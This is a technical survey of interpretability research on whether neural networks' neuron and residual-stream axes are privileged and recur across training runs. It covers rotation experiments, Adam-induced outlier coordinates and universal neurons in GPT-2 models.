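We can rotate the residual stream without changing the network's output if we also rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. LayerNorm complicates this slightly because it multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, which we must first move into the next layer's weights. It also subtracts the average of all the coordinates, so the rotation must not change the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Every block shares the same stream, so the whole model must use one rotation. Jordan and colleagues describe the same constraint in ResNets, where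 all layers that feed one residual stream must use the same permutation.

Two transformers trained from different seeds could differ by a rotation of the residual stream and still have identical MLP neurons, possibly in a different order. A merging method that only reorders coordinates could fail on these networks, so its failure would be weak evidence that the neurons differ. A method that also allows rotations avoids this problem, but a low loss barrier could still come from robustness to noise or from agreement in a few strong directions. A more direct test is to measure the correlations between matched MLP neurons and compare them with a rotated baseline.

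## Rotating a layer to test whether its neurons matter

Some experiments build a rotation into a network and check whether the later layers can adapt to it, which tests whether the network can work along arbitrary axes. Others test whether separate training runs reach the same axes. They record activations from two networks, rotate one set of recordings without changing either network, and check whether the match gets worse. The image classifiers in these experiments depend heavily on their own axes. Axes from different runs agree better than random ones would, but far from completely.

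### Rotating a layer and retraining the rest

The earlier example with two ReLU neurons showed that later layers can't always undo a rotation. Brown and colleagues measured how much this matters in a Myrtle-CNN, a small convolutional classifier that they had trained to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their procedure was:

1. Multiply the first layer's values, just before the nonlinearity, by a random rotation matrix O₁.
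2. Freeze the rotated layer, so that further training can't change it.
3. Retrain all the later layers on the same data.
4. Rotate and freeze the second layer, retrain the layers after it, and continue through the network in this way.

Retraining could completely undo the rotations in a linear network, but it failed to do so in the Myrtle-CNN. Accuracy fell significantly, and it fell further as the rotations reached deeper layers. Error also rose when Brown and colleagues froze and rotated only one layer at a time.

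For comparison, they gave the early layers random weights and trained only the later ones. Leaving the early layers untrained raised the error by about as much as rotating the trained layers did.

A rotation can do so much damage partly because it randomizes everything about a layer's weights W except WᵀW. If we leave out the biases, the rotated layer has weights OW, and since OᵀO is the identity matrix, (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. This product determines how far apart any two inputs are just before the nonlinearity. If W is itself a rotation, then OW is another random rotation, and nothing that training put into W survives. A real layer, once rotated, would still amplify some input patterns more than others. But the rotated layers did about as badly as random ones, so this amplification seems to have been of little use without the original axes.

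The rotate-and-retrain experiment is strong evidence that a trained nonlinear layer can't use just any axes, but it doesn't show that only one set would work. A layer with n neurons has n! orderings that are all exactly as good as the original, and a random rotation of a wide layer will practically never land near any of them. It would miss other good sets of axes just as easily, even if there were millions. Separate training runs could therefore each find a different set, and the experiment would still give the same result.

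The earliest layers show how the two questions differ. They tolerated rotation better than later layers did, which suggests that their exact axes matter less. Yet neurons from different seeds matched best in the early layers, both in the 2015 experiment and in the later ImageNet comparisons, although some of that match would remain after a rotation.

### Turning one network's axes gradually

*Soft Matching Distance* compares the axes of two networks directly. Let X and Y hold the activations of a layer in each network, with one column per neuron. The method draws a random rotation Q and applies only part of it to X, using

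Q^α = exp(α log Q)

where exp and log are the matrix exponential and logarithm, and α runs from 0 to 1. A rotation in many dimensions turns a number of separate planes, each by its own angle, and Q^α turns each plane by a fraction α of that angle. If Q turns a plane by 120 degrees, Q^0.25 turns it by 30 degrees. At α = 0 the network keeps its own axes, and at α = 1 its axes are random. At each step, the method computes the soft-matching score between XQ^α and Y.

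If the arbitrary basis hypothesis were right, rotating X's axes would on average leave the score the same, because they would already point in random directions relative to Y's. If the two networks share axes, the score should start high and fall as X's axes are rotated.

Suppose that Y is an exact reordered copy of X and that the neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A rotated neuron's correlation with its true partner is then, on average, the mean of cos(αθ) over the angles θ of the planes. In a wide layer these angles cover the full circle almost evenly, so the mean is close to sin(πα)/(πα):

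| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true partner | 1 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0 |

The first quarter of the rotation therefore weakens even a perfect match only slightly. The soft-matching score wouldn't fall to 0, because the procedure can pick new partners that happen to correlate with the rotated neurons.

*Soft Matching Distance* compared ResNet20 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, ResNet20 with VGG16, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. In both early and late convolutional layers, the score was significantly higher along the original axes than along random ones, and it fell gradually as the axes rotated from the original to the random ones. The axes agreed somewhat even between networks with different architectures or training data, so the agreement can't depend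 entirely on the networks sharing both.

The paper plots these results as curves without stating the size of the drop numerically. It calls the bases "similar (though obviously not identical)". In the ImageNet classifiers described earlier, the original axes' scores ranged from slightly above those of rotated axes to three times as high, depending on the layer.

### Why the two conclusions are compatible

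Brown and colleagues conclude that networks don't converge to a unique basis, while *Soft Matching Distance* supports the convergent basis hypothesis. The two papers disagree less than these conclusions suggest, because both studied ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and used similar measures. For layers of equal width, the soft-matching score is essentially the average correlation between matched neurons that Brown and colleagues measured. The papers differ mainly in what they compared this correlation with.

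| Baseline for two trained networks | Result | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect correlation of 1 | Far lower | Whether the networks are reordered copies |
| Two untrained networks | Lower, except at the narrowest width | Whether training raises the average correlation |
| The same two networks, with one rotated | Higher | Whether their axes agree better than random axes |

All three results can hold at once. Matched neurons in the merging experiments typically had a correlation of about 0.4. This is far too low for the networks to be reordered copies of each other, but it could still be well above the correlation after a rotation. The evidence is against a "unique" basis in the sense that every run reaches the same axes. The evidence for convergence supports only the weaker claim that the axes of different runs are more alike than expected by chance.

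Rotating the untrained networks as well would show how much of their correlation depends on the axes. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* did this for pairs of Pythia language models of five sizes. Before training, the original axes scored 0.003 higher than rotated ones on average, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. After training, the difference was 0.014. These measurements are for residual stream coordinates, so the numbers may be quite different for the channels of an image classifier, but they show that training can bring axes into slightly closer agreement.

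A correlation of 1 may also be an unfair target, because if two networks contain partly different information, no choice of axes will make all their neurons match. *Partially canonical axes* therefore uses gradient descent to search for the rotation that gives the best match, and scores it on inputs that the search didn't use. This estimates the highest score any rotation could reach. The original axes of language models scored far below that, but the paper notes that those of image classifiers come much closer.

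These scores are averages, so a clear advantage over rotated axes could come from a few neurons that recur almost exactly or from every neuron matching slightly better.

### Shared axes in brains and networks

Neuroscientists also debate whether individual neurons' responses matter or only the overall pattern of activity does. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) looked for shared axes in several types of brain data and in convolutional networks. They found consistent axes across individuals and across networks with different architectures and learning objectives. Brains and networks also shared axes if the networks were trained on the same sense, such as vision.

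Some of this evidence comes from brain scans, where each axis is a voxel, a small block of tissue that contains many thousands of neurons. Two people could therefore have similar voxels without having similar individual neurons.

*Soft Matching Distance* suggests that the agreement with brains isn't a general side effect of how the measure works. It compared four ImageNet classifiers with brain scans of four people who viewed the same 1,000 images. Linear regression, which ignores the classifiers' axes, barely distinguished between the classifiers or between three visual pathways in the brain. Soft matching showed a closer match in the pathway that neuroscientists associate with object recognition, and within that pathway, convolutional networks matched better than transformers.

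Khosla and colleagues also report that the shared axes have advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages. For example, if one neuron indicates whether a face is present, a later neuron can get this information through a single connection. A random rotation would spread the information over the whole layer, so the later neuron would need a connection to nearly every neuron in it.

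If certain axes are useful, pushing a network away from them should make it less accurate. To test this, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 AlexNet and Myrtle-CNN networks on CIFAR-10. They trained each network to classify images while also making one of its layers as similar as possible, or as dissimilar as possible, to the same layer of a reference network, as measured by soft matching. For every layer, the networks trained to match the reference were more accurate than those trained to differ from it, and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

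Srivastava and colleagues take this as evidence that particular axes help a network with a nonlinearity perform well. But soft matching depends on what a layer represents as well as its axes. A network can lower its matching score by dropping useful features, which would also make it less accurate. The networks trained to match the reference may also have benefited from copying features that another network had already learned. Training some networks to match a rotated copy of the reference layer would help separate these explanations, since the copy would have the same features along arbitrary axes.

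### Changing the nonlinearity

If the nonlinearity makes a layer's axes special, then a nonlinearity that acts along different axes should make those special instead. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this with new activation functions. An ordinary tanh layer applies tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, to each neuron separately. The simplest way to apply it along other axes is to rotate the activations, apply tanh, and rotate back:

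f(x) = Qᵀ tanh(Qx)

The special directions are now the rows of Q, and the neurons' directions have no special role in the function. Bird's functions can also have more or fewer special directions than neurons.

Bird used these functions in autoencoders trained on MNIST and CIFAR images. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. Other parts of training might also favor some axes, so Bird used plain gradient descent with momentum, drew the initial weights from a normal distribution, and left out normalization and penalties on the weights. The compressed layer also had no nonlinearity directly before it. Any clustering of its activations along special directions therefore had to come from the learned weights.

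To look for clustering, Bird imagines a spotlight that shines outward from zero and turns through the plane between two special directions. At each angle, the measure is the fraction of inputs whose activations fall inside the beam. With d as an activation vector scaled to length 1, and b as the direction of the spotlight, an input counts if

d · b ≥ 0.9

which means that the two directions are within about 26 degrees of each other. In a layer of 24 neurons, this beam would catch fewer than one in a billion directions chosen uniformly at random.

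Before training, the fraction was very low. After training, it rose and fell as the beam passed the special directions, changing by about 90% of the dataset in some planes but staying near zero in many others. Bird also swept the beam between random directions and between the ordinary neuron axes of a trained network with ten neurons. Neither sweep showed the same rise and fall, though the one between neuron axes had a small peak that did not line up with those axes. The activations had aligned with the axes of the nonlinearity rather than with the neurons.

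This is better evidence about the cause of the alignment than a correlation between two trained networks, because Bird chose the special directions and the activations then aligned with them. The form of the alignment could vary, however. When the special directions formed a simplex, a set of evenly spaced directions with one more direction than there are neurons, the activations consistently pointed away from them.

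The 90% figure also needs some care, because if a single beam contains nearly all the images, their activations all point in roughly the same direction, and that direction does little to distinguish the images. Bird suggests that the layer's biases may be involved but doesn't establish the cause. Some special directions did distinguish between classes of CIFAR images. One had strongly negative values for ships and airplanes and positive values for frogs and horses, which Bird interprets as a contrast between sky or water and woodland. But Bird picked these examples by hand, and other directions showed no such differences.

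Bird didn't compare networks trained from different seeds. Two runs with the same nonlinearity would have the same special directions, but they could use them for different features. One run might have an axis for sky and another for water, while the other run has one axis for both and a second for fur. The nonlinearity can therefore explain why a basis is privileged without explaining why it would be convergent.

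### Giving two networks the same early layers

The features a layer's individual neurons can represent depend on what the layer receives from earlier layers, so small differences in early layers could lead to different neurons in later ones. Brown and colleagues tested this by training one network, copying its first few blocks of layers into a second network, and freezing them. They then trained the rest of the second network from new random weights.

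Sharing just two blocks significantly raised the correlation between matched neurons, both in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Brown and colleagues also fed the early layers of one ConvNeXt directly into the later layers of another, without reordering any neurons. The combined networks made fewer errors when the two originals had shared their first blocks.

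The result suggests that some of the disagreement between ordinary training runs begins in the early layers and carries over to later ones. However, both architectures have residual connections, which add each block's input to its output. The output of the shared blocks therefore remains part of the later activations in both networks. This alone would make those activations more similar, so the rise in correlation may overstate how closely the newly trained neurons agree.

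## Coordinate axes of the transformer residual stream

The experiments so far mostly concern layers with an elementwise nonlinearity, which distinguishes the coordinate axes from other directions. The axes of a transformer's residual stream are also somewhat special, although we would expect them to be arbitrary because no such nonlinearity acts on the stream. Much of the evidence suggests that the training algorithm is the cause.

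### Why the axes should be arbitrary

Let x be the residual stream's vector at one position in the text. Each block reads from the stream by multiplying x by a matrix, such as the MLP's W_in, and writes to it by adding the output of another matrix, such as W_out.

Suppose we first replace W_out with RW_out, where R is a rotation matrix, and apply the same rotation to everything else that writes to the stream, including the embedding, which supplies its first vector. The stream is the sum of these rotated terms, so it now holds Rx instead of x.

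Next, we undo the rotation wherever a block reads from the stream. If we replace W_in with W_inRᵀ, the MLP computes W_inRᵀRx = W_in x, as before. Its neurons have the same activations and the model gives the same output, but every coordinate of the stream is now a mixture of the old ones.

A normalization step comes between the stream and each read. RMSNorm commutes with rotation, as *ARO* (2026) notes, because it divides a vector by the root-mean-square of its coordinates, and rotation preserves length. LayerNorm needs the adjustments described earlier. Engineers rely on this freedom to rotate the stream. For example, *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to rotate a trained model's stream so that some directions can be deleted with little damage.

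Ordinary gradient descent doesn't favor any axes either. According to *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023), if two networks differ only by such a rotation and SGD trains both on the same data in the same order, their outputs stay identical at every step. Drawing the initial weights from a normal distribution also doesn't favor any axes, because every rotation of the weights is equally likely.

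### Outlier coordinates and the kurtosis test

In real language models, the axes of the residual stream don't seem arbitrary. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. If the axes were arbitrary, a strong feature would point in a random direction and contribute about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates, or about 3% in their 200-million-parameter model, which had 1,280 coordinates. Instead, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that sometimes exceeded 6 in absolute value, their threshold for an outlier.

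To avoid depending on a threshold, they also measured kurtosis. For the vector of a single token, it is

kurtosis = mean of (x_j − μ)⁴ / [mean of (x_j − μ)²]²

where both means run over the coordinates j, and μ is the average coordinate. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a few extreme values raise it sharply. Suppose 1,279 coordinates come from a standard normal distribution and the last one equals 20. The kurtosis is then about 74. After a random rotation, the outlier adds only about 0.6 to a typical coordinate, and the kurtosis returns to about 3.

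In a space with many dimensions, the coordinates of a random direction behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, and so do those of sums of such directions. Features in random directions should therefore give a kurtosis of 3. The model's own axes gave far higher values, while a random rotation of the same activations gave almost exactly 3. High kurtosis is evidence that the model's axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 would not have ruled that out, because features with normally distributed activations could also give that value along special axes.

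### Normalization, precision and Adam

Elhage and colleagues considered three possible causes. The first was LayerNorm, which multiplies each coordinate by its own factor. They replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that multiplies the whole vector by a single factor. The model performed just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

Numerical precision was the second candidate. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so keeping large and small features on separate coordinates might help. But rotating the finished model's weights changed its loss by far less than a change of seed would. To check whether precision mattered during training, the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. One model used the same rotation at every read and reversed it at every write, while the other used a different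 rotation each time.

Both models learned as well as the original, and both streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. But in the model with one shared rotation, the outliers reappeared after the rotation, in the coordinates that the blocks used internally. In the model with a different rotation at each read, only small traces of them remained, mostly in early layers. The outliers therefore aligned with the axes in which the model stored its weights, and grew large only when all the blocks used the same axes.

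This fits the third candidate, Adam, the usual algorithm for training transformers. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Plain gradient descent moves in proportion to (3, 1), but Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1), because it divides each number by its own size. If we rotate the weights by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), and Adam's step is again proportional to (1, 1). In the original axes, that step is (1.41, 0), so the direction Adam moves depends on which axes we use to describe the weights.

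Elhage and colleagues suspect Adam because they ruled out other explanations, but they say their experiments don't conclusively establish it as the cause. They never trained a model with a different optimizer.

### Later tests of the optimizer explanation

In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter language model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With SGD, it stayed near 0, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

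SGD differs from Adam in more than its treatment of axes. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of the axes with an optimizer called OrthoAdam. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. This keeps Adam's scaling, but the scaling no longer follows the axes of the weights. The table shows results for GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

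| Optimizer and changes | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8× longer training | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8× longer training | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam, standard softmax | 323.0 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam, RMSNorm with a factor per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam, LayerNorm | 188.4 | 26.6 |

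The first five rows strongly support the optimizer explanation. RMSProp, which scales each weight separately as Adam does, also produced outliers, and rotating Adam's scaling removed them with almost no downside.

The last three rows show that OrthoAdam alone did not prevent the outliers. Except where the table notes a change, the models used RMSNorm with a single factor for all coordinates and a modified softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. A standard softmax makes each head's attention add up to 1, so when no token is useful to a head, it often attends to the first one. The modified version allows the total to fall below 1. Restoring either the standard softmax or RMSNorm's separate factor for each coordinate brought the outliers back, even under OrthoAdam. With the separate factors, the kurtosis was higher than the corresponding Adam model's 230.4.

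Elhage and colleagues had shown that outliers can arise without per-coordinate factors in the normalization. Kaul and colleagues' results suggest that such factors can also produce outliers by themselves. With a standard softmax, the outliers were mostly confined to the first token. In longer training runs, OrthoAdam lowered the average kurtosis of later tokens from 141.5 to 20.2, but that of the first token only from 514.9 to 446.4.

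Adam alone isn't enough to produce large outliers either. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) found large outliers with every kind of normalization they tried. They then removed the normalization layers and made other changes to keep training stable. Models with 1.2 billion parameters trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, still reached the same perplexity, but their kurtosis was up to 10,000 times lower.

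One explanation is that outliers let a model with normalization rescale its other activations. Normalization divides the whole vector by its size, so a single huge value shrinks all the others. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that activations stayed small throughout training in a 24-billion-parameter model with a separate rescaling mechanism, which supports this explanation. The explanation doesn't account for why outliers lie along coordinate axes, since a large value in any direction would shrink the others equally well. Adam's scaling could be the reason for this alignment.

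An equation from He and colleagues' analysis helps to show how. Let X hold the stream's activations, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each of d coordinates, scaled so that the average squared activation is 1. Then

Σ_j (XᵀX)_jj² + Σ_{i≠j} (XᵀX)_ij² = Σ_{a,b} (XXᵀ)_ab²

The first sum is n²d times their version of kurtosis, and is large when a few coordinates carry most of the activation. The second is large when different coordinates vary together. The right-hand side depends only on the similarities between the inputs' vectors, so a rotation can't change it. If training makes these vectors more alike, at least one sum on the left must grow. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that with Adam the growth goes into the first sum, while with SOAP, an optimizer that scales updates along rotated axes, more of it goes into the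 second. That paper studies image compression, but He and colleagues found that SOAP also reduces outliers in transformers.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) tested Adam's sensitivity to axes in attention heads, where queries and keys can also rotate together without changing the output. Singh trained pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function but had differently rotated heads. After one step of Adam, the outputs of the rotated pairs differed about 10,000 times more than those of two copies separated by a tiny perturbation. Under SGD, the rotated pairs stayed as close as the perturbed ones.

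Adam treats two coordinates alike if they differ only in position or sign, so the numbering of the residual stream's coordinates is as arbitrary as the numbering of neurons.

Some of Adam's dependence on axes is useful. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam trains transformers less well when all their weights are randomly rotated together. Elhage and colleagues' rotated models performed no worse, probably because their rotations mixed only the coordinates of the residual stream, while a rotation of all the weights also mixes weights from different neurons and layers.

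### Whether the axes recur across models

Outliers show that the axes are special within a model, but two models with outliers could still use their coordinates for different things. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* compares coordinates between 12 language models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Mamba, Qwen 3 and Pythia families. Its main comparison pairs Pythia-160M with each of the other 11 models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from another seed, which is the only pair that isolates the effect of the seed.

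The researchers ran 627 sentences through each model and averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each sentence. They paired the two models' coordinates by semi-matching, ignoring the sign of each correlation. They chose partners using 60% of the sentences and scored the pairs on a separate 20%, so a chance match would not raise the score. They then repeated the procedure after randomly rotating one model's stream.

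The average correlation was 0.27 along the original axes and 0.25 along rotated ones. The difference was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) and was positive for all 12 pairs. The two Pythia seeds had the highest correlation, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it lowered the others. Sharing an architecture and training set therefore made the models more similar, but their similarity did not depend noticeably more on the original axes.

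The average score is about 8% higher than with rotated axes, so more than nine tenths of it would remain if the axes were arbitrary. This gain is near the bottom of the range that Kapoor and colleagues found for layers of ImageNet classifiers, though the two studies matched coordinates by different rules. The consistency across pairs is also slightly less impressive because every pair includes the same Pythia model. But the comparisons between Pythia seeds at five sizes, described earlier, showed a similar gain.

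In those comparisons, the advantage grew mostly after about 60 billion tokens of training and kept growing until the end. Kapoor and colleagues found that agreement under rotation between Pythia seeds peaked long before that point. The geometry of the stream seems to converge early, while its axes come to agree slightly more much later.

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) found less agreement between two models of GPT-2 Small's size trained from different seeds. Oskin first aligned the models using the directions from which they read out their predictions. In the middle layers, the directions for the same concepts were still about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions, whereas they would have lined up if one stream were a rotated or reordered copy of the other. Oskin could also choose random axes before training and make the middle layers adopt them, with no loss of quality.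 These results are evidence against anything close to a fixed set of axes, but such a comparison could easily miss an advantage as small as 0.02.

### Where training runs diverge

In the experiment described in the previous section, Brown and colleagues froze two shared early blocks, originally to test whether the residual stream carries the axes of the early layers through the whole network. They thought it might because the stream runs almost unchanged from the first layers to the last. If so, sharing the early layers should make the later neurons of two runs match better, and it did in both ConvNeXt and the vision transformer.

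They also examined ResNet-20, which normally applies a nonlinearity to its residual stream after each block. Removing this nonlinearity made little difference to how well neurons matched when early layers were shared. The effect therefore neither requires a nonlinearity on the stream nor gets stronger without one.

If each layer's axes were set independently, sharing two blocks between runs would barely improve how well the axes match in the other blocks. The differences between runs therefore seem to originate in the first few blocks, though part of the improvement comes from the shared activations that remain in the stream.

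Runs also seem to diverge early in training. Singh merged pairs of transformers that computed the same function at initialization but had heads rotated relative to each other. Averaging their weights after training with Adam raised the loss by 0.052 nats, even when Singh first rotated one model to match the other. Averaging did not raise the loss for copies that had shared a short initial period of training. This resembles Sharma and colleagues' result for image classifiers that shared their first five epochs.

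### From matching axes to their cause

The stream's axes match slightly better than chance, so a match between coordinates does not by itself show that an elementwise nonlinearity produced it. The optimizer, the normalization and shared early layers can all make some axes special. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) proves a related result, that the training procedure of a linear autoencoder can determine whether even the distances between inputs agree across runs.

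The same uncertainty applies to MLP neurons, because Adam scales their weights individually too. Even without Adam, Bird's autoencoders aligned with the axes of their nonlinearity, but Bird didn't compare seeds.

The nonlinearity may also affect the residual stream indirectly. *Partially canonical axes* suggests that Adam could cause a coordinate of the stream to receive most of its input from a few MLP neurons. If those neurons recur across models, the coordinate would recur with them. The paper doesn't test this. One test would be to train several seeds with Adam and several with OrthoAdam, then measure how well the MLP neurons and the stream coordinates match across seeds, relative to rotated baselines. If OrthoAdam removed the match in the stream but not in the neurons, Adam would be responsible for aligning the stream with the neurons' axes, and the neurons' own agreement would need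 another explanation.

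## Universal neurons in GPT-2 models trained from five seeds

MLP neurons have an elementwise nonlinearity, which the residual stream lacks, so there is more reason to expect them to recur across training runs. Researchers compared GPT-2 models trained from five seeds and found that about 1% to 4% of the neurons had a close counterpart in the other models. Those neurons fire rarely and have unusually large weights.

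### The five-seed experiment

In *Identifying and controlling important neurons in neural machine translation* (2018), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues looked for important neurons in translation models by comparing separately trained copies. Gurnee and colleagues name that paper as an inspiration for their experiment and cite it for the view that components shared by several models are likely to be more fundamental.

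The researchers used replications of GPT-2 that Karamcheti and colleagues trained in 2021. There are five GPT-2 Small models and five GPT-2 Medium models, labeled a to e at each size, each trained from its own seed. At each size, the researchers used model a as the reference and looked for partners for its neurons in b, c, d and e. They ran the same analysis on Pythia-160M.

The text was 100 million tokens from the test set of the Pile, cut into passages of 512 tokens. Padding, line breaks and the marker that opens each passage were left out. For GPT-2 Medium, comparing every neuron of model a with every neuron of the other four models requires about 39 billion correlations, and the rotated baseline requires the same number again.

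Storing the activations of two GPT-2 Medium models would take about 39 terabytes at two bytes per number. (The paper's figure is 36 petabytes, which looks like a slip for terabytes.) Gurnee and colleagues avoided this by rewriting the correlation in terms of running totals:

ρ_xy = (Σxy − n x̄ȳ) / [√(Σx² − n x̄²) √(Σy² − n ȳ²)]

Here n is the number of tokens, and x̄ and ȳ are the two neurons' average activations. After each batch of text, the program updates the sums and discards the activations. Σxy needs a table with one entry for every pair of neurons, so doubling the number of neurons in each model makes the table four times as large. This memory requirement and the cost of training several large models from scratch limited the study to small models.

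### How many neurons had a counterpart

A neuron counted as universal if its excess correlation averaged above 0.5 across the four comparison models. Excess correlation is how much more strongly a neuron correlated with another model's real neurons than with rotated ones. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met this threshold.

| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
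| GPT-2 Small | 36,864 | 4.16% | 1,530 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 98,304 | 1.23% | 1,250 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | 460 |

(1,253 neurons are actually 1.27% of 98,304, so one of the paper's two figures for GPT-2 Medium is slightly off.)

These numbers are small, but chance can't account for them. If the neuron axes were arbitrary, the excess correlation would be close to zero, and an average above 0.5 over four models would be extremely unlikely. Some axes therefore recur across these models, though Gurnee and colleagues also take the low share of universal neurons as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

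The threshold is much stricter than the one in the 2015 experiment, which required a raw correlation of only 0.5. A GPT-2 neuron with a baseline of 0.25 needs an average correlation above 0.75. Because the thresholds differ, the gap between 1.23% and the 83% of first-layer AlexNet neurons that had a partner does not show that language models converge far less.

An average over four models could also hide large differences between them. A neuron with excess correlations of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 would average 0.525 and qualify as universal, despite having no close partner in two of the models. To check for this, Gurnee and colleagues found each neuron's highest correlation in each of the four models, then subtracted the smallest of these values from the largest. The average difference was 0.049 for all neurons and 0.105 for universal ones, so a neuron with a close partner in one model usually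 has one in all four. The difference is probably smaller for all neurons because most of their correlations are low, which leaves little room for them to vary.

The researchers compared the other models only with model a, so they didn't measure whether a neuron's partners in b and c match each other. High correlations with the neuron in a do imply some correlation between its partners. If two neurons each have a correlation of r with a third, their correlation with each other is at least 2r² − 1, which is 0.28 for r = 0.8 and 0.62 for r = 0.9. If the parts of their activations that the third neuron doesn't predict are uncorrelated, their correlation is r², or 0.64 and 0.81 for the same values. Under the same assumption, the typical correlation of 0.4 between matched neurons in the merging experiments would imply a correlation of only 0.16 between two partners of the same neuron.

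A neuron's best match in another model also tended to be at a similar depth. The search covered all layers, and in a 24-layer model a random match would be in the same layer only about 4% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that neurons specialize by depth. But this result covers all neurons, including the great majority without a close counterpart. Such a neuron's best match may be in the same layer just because activations at the same depth vary with similar things, so the result is more informative about layers than about individual neurons. Researchers working on larger models could still use it to save computation by comparing only nearby layers.

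### What universal neurons have in common

Gurnee and colleagues then compared the universal neurons with other neurons in the same layer. Several of their measurements concern the pre-activation, w_in · x + b_in, the neuron's value before GELU is applied. GELU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps large negative values to nearly zero, so a neuron with a strongly negative pre-activation is effectively off.

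Universal neurons typically had a large negative bias and a strongly negative average pre-activation, so they were off on most tokens. Their pre-activations also had high skew, meaning a long tail on the positive side, and high kurtosis, measured here over tokens instead of coordinates. For example, a neuron whose pre-activation is −2 on 99% of tokens and 6 on the remaining 1% has a skew of about 9.8 and a kurtosis of about 98. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, and most non-universal neurons were close to those values.

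A monosemantic neuron would show this pattern, because it fires only when its one feature is present. Gurnee and colleagues had predicted that universal neurons would be monosemantic, and when they inspected the neurons, they found that many had clear interpretations and fell into a few families. Skew and kurtosis alone are weaker evidence, because they can show that a neuron fires rarely but not how many features it responds to. If the neuron in the example responded to two unrelated features, each on a different 1% of tokens, its skew would still be 6.9 and its kurtosis 48.

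Universal neurons also had large weights, as measured by ‖w_in‖² + ‖w_out‖². Weight decay penalizes this quantity during training, so a neuron should keep large weights only if they reduce the loss enough to offset the penalty. Gurnee and colleagues infer that universal neurons are important to the model. This is plausible, but they found that most of the neurons with the largest weights responded to the marker at the start of a passage, and they considered these neurons relatively uninteresting.

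Part of the profile may come from how universality is defined, because rarely active neurons probably have a lower baseline and therefore a higher excess correlation. The definition can't explain all of it, because even a neuron with a baseline of zero needs an average correlation above 0.5 to count as universal. Repeating the comparison for neurons with a high raw correlation would show how much of the profile is due to the baseline.

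Neurons that are active on nearly every token mostly had a low excess correlation. Almost all of them had incoming and outgoing weights that pointed in nearly opposite directions, and most were in the first quarter of the network. When such a neuron detects a pattern in the residual stream, it adds roughly the negative of that pattern, which partly erases it. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't fully understand this, and they couldn't explain why the cosine similarity between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights rarely went above about 0.8 or below about -0.8.

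### Why GPT-2 Small has more

The share of universal neurons in GPT-2 Small is more than three times that in GPT-2 Medium. GPT-2 Small also has more universal neurons in absolute terms, although it has little more than a third as many neurons overall. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, which would fit a finding by Bills and colleagues (2023) that fewer neurons in larger models have good natural-language explanations. But Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open, and their results for Pythia-160M are evidence against size being the only cause.

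| | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| Neurons per layer | 3,072 | 4,096 | 3,072 |
| Width of residual stream | 768 | 1,024 | 768 |
| Training text | OpenWebText | OpenWebText | The Pile |
| Longest passage, in tokens | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Position information | Absolute | Absolute | Rotary |
| Dropout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

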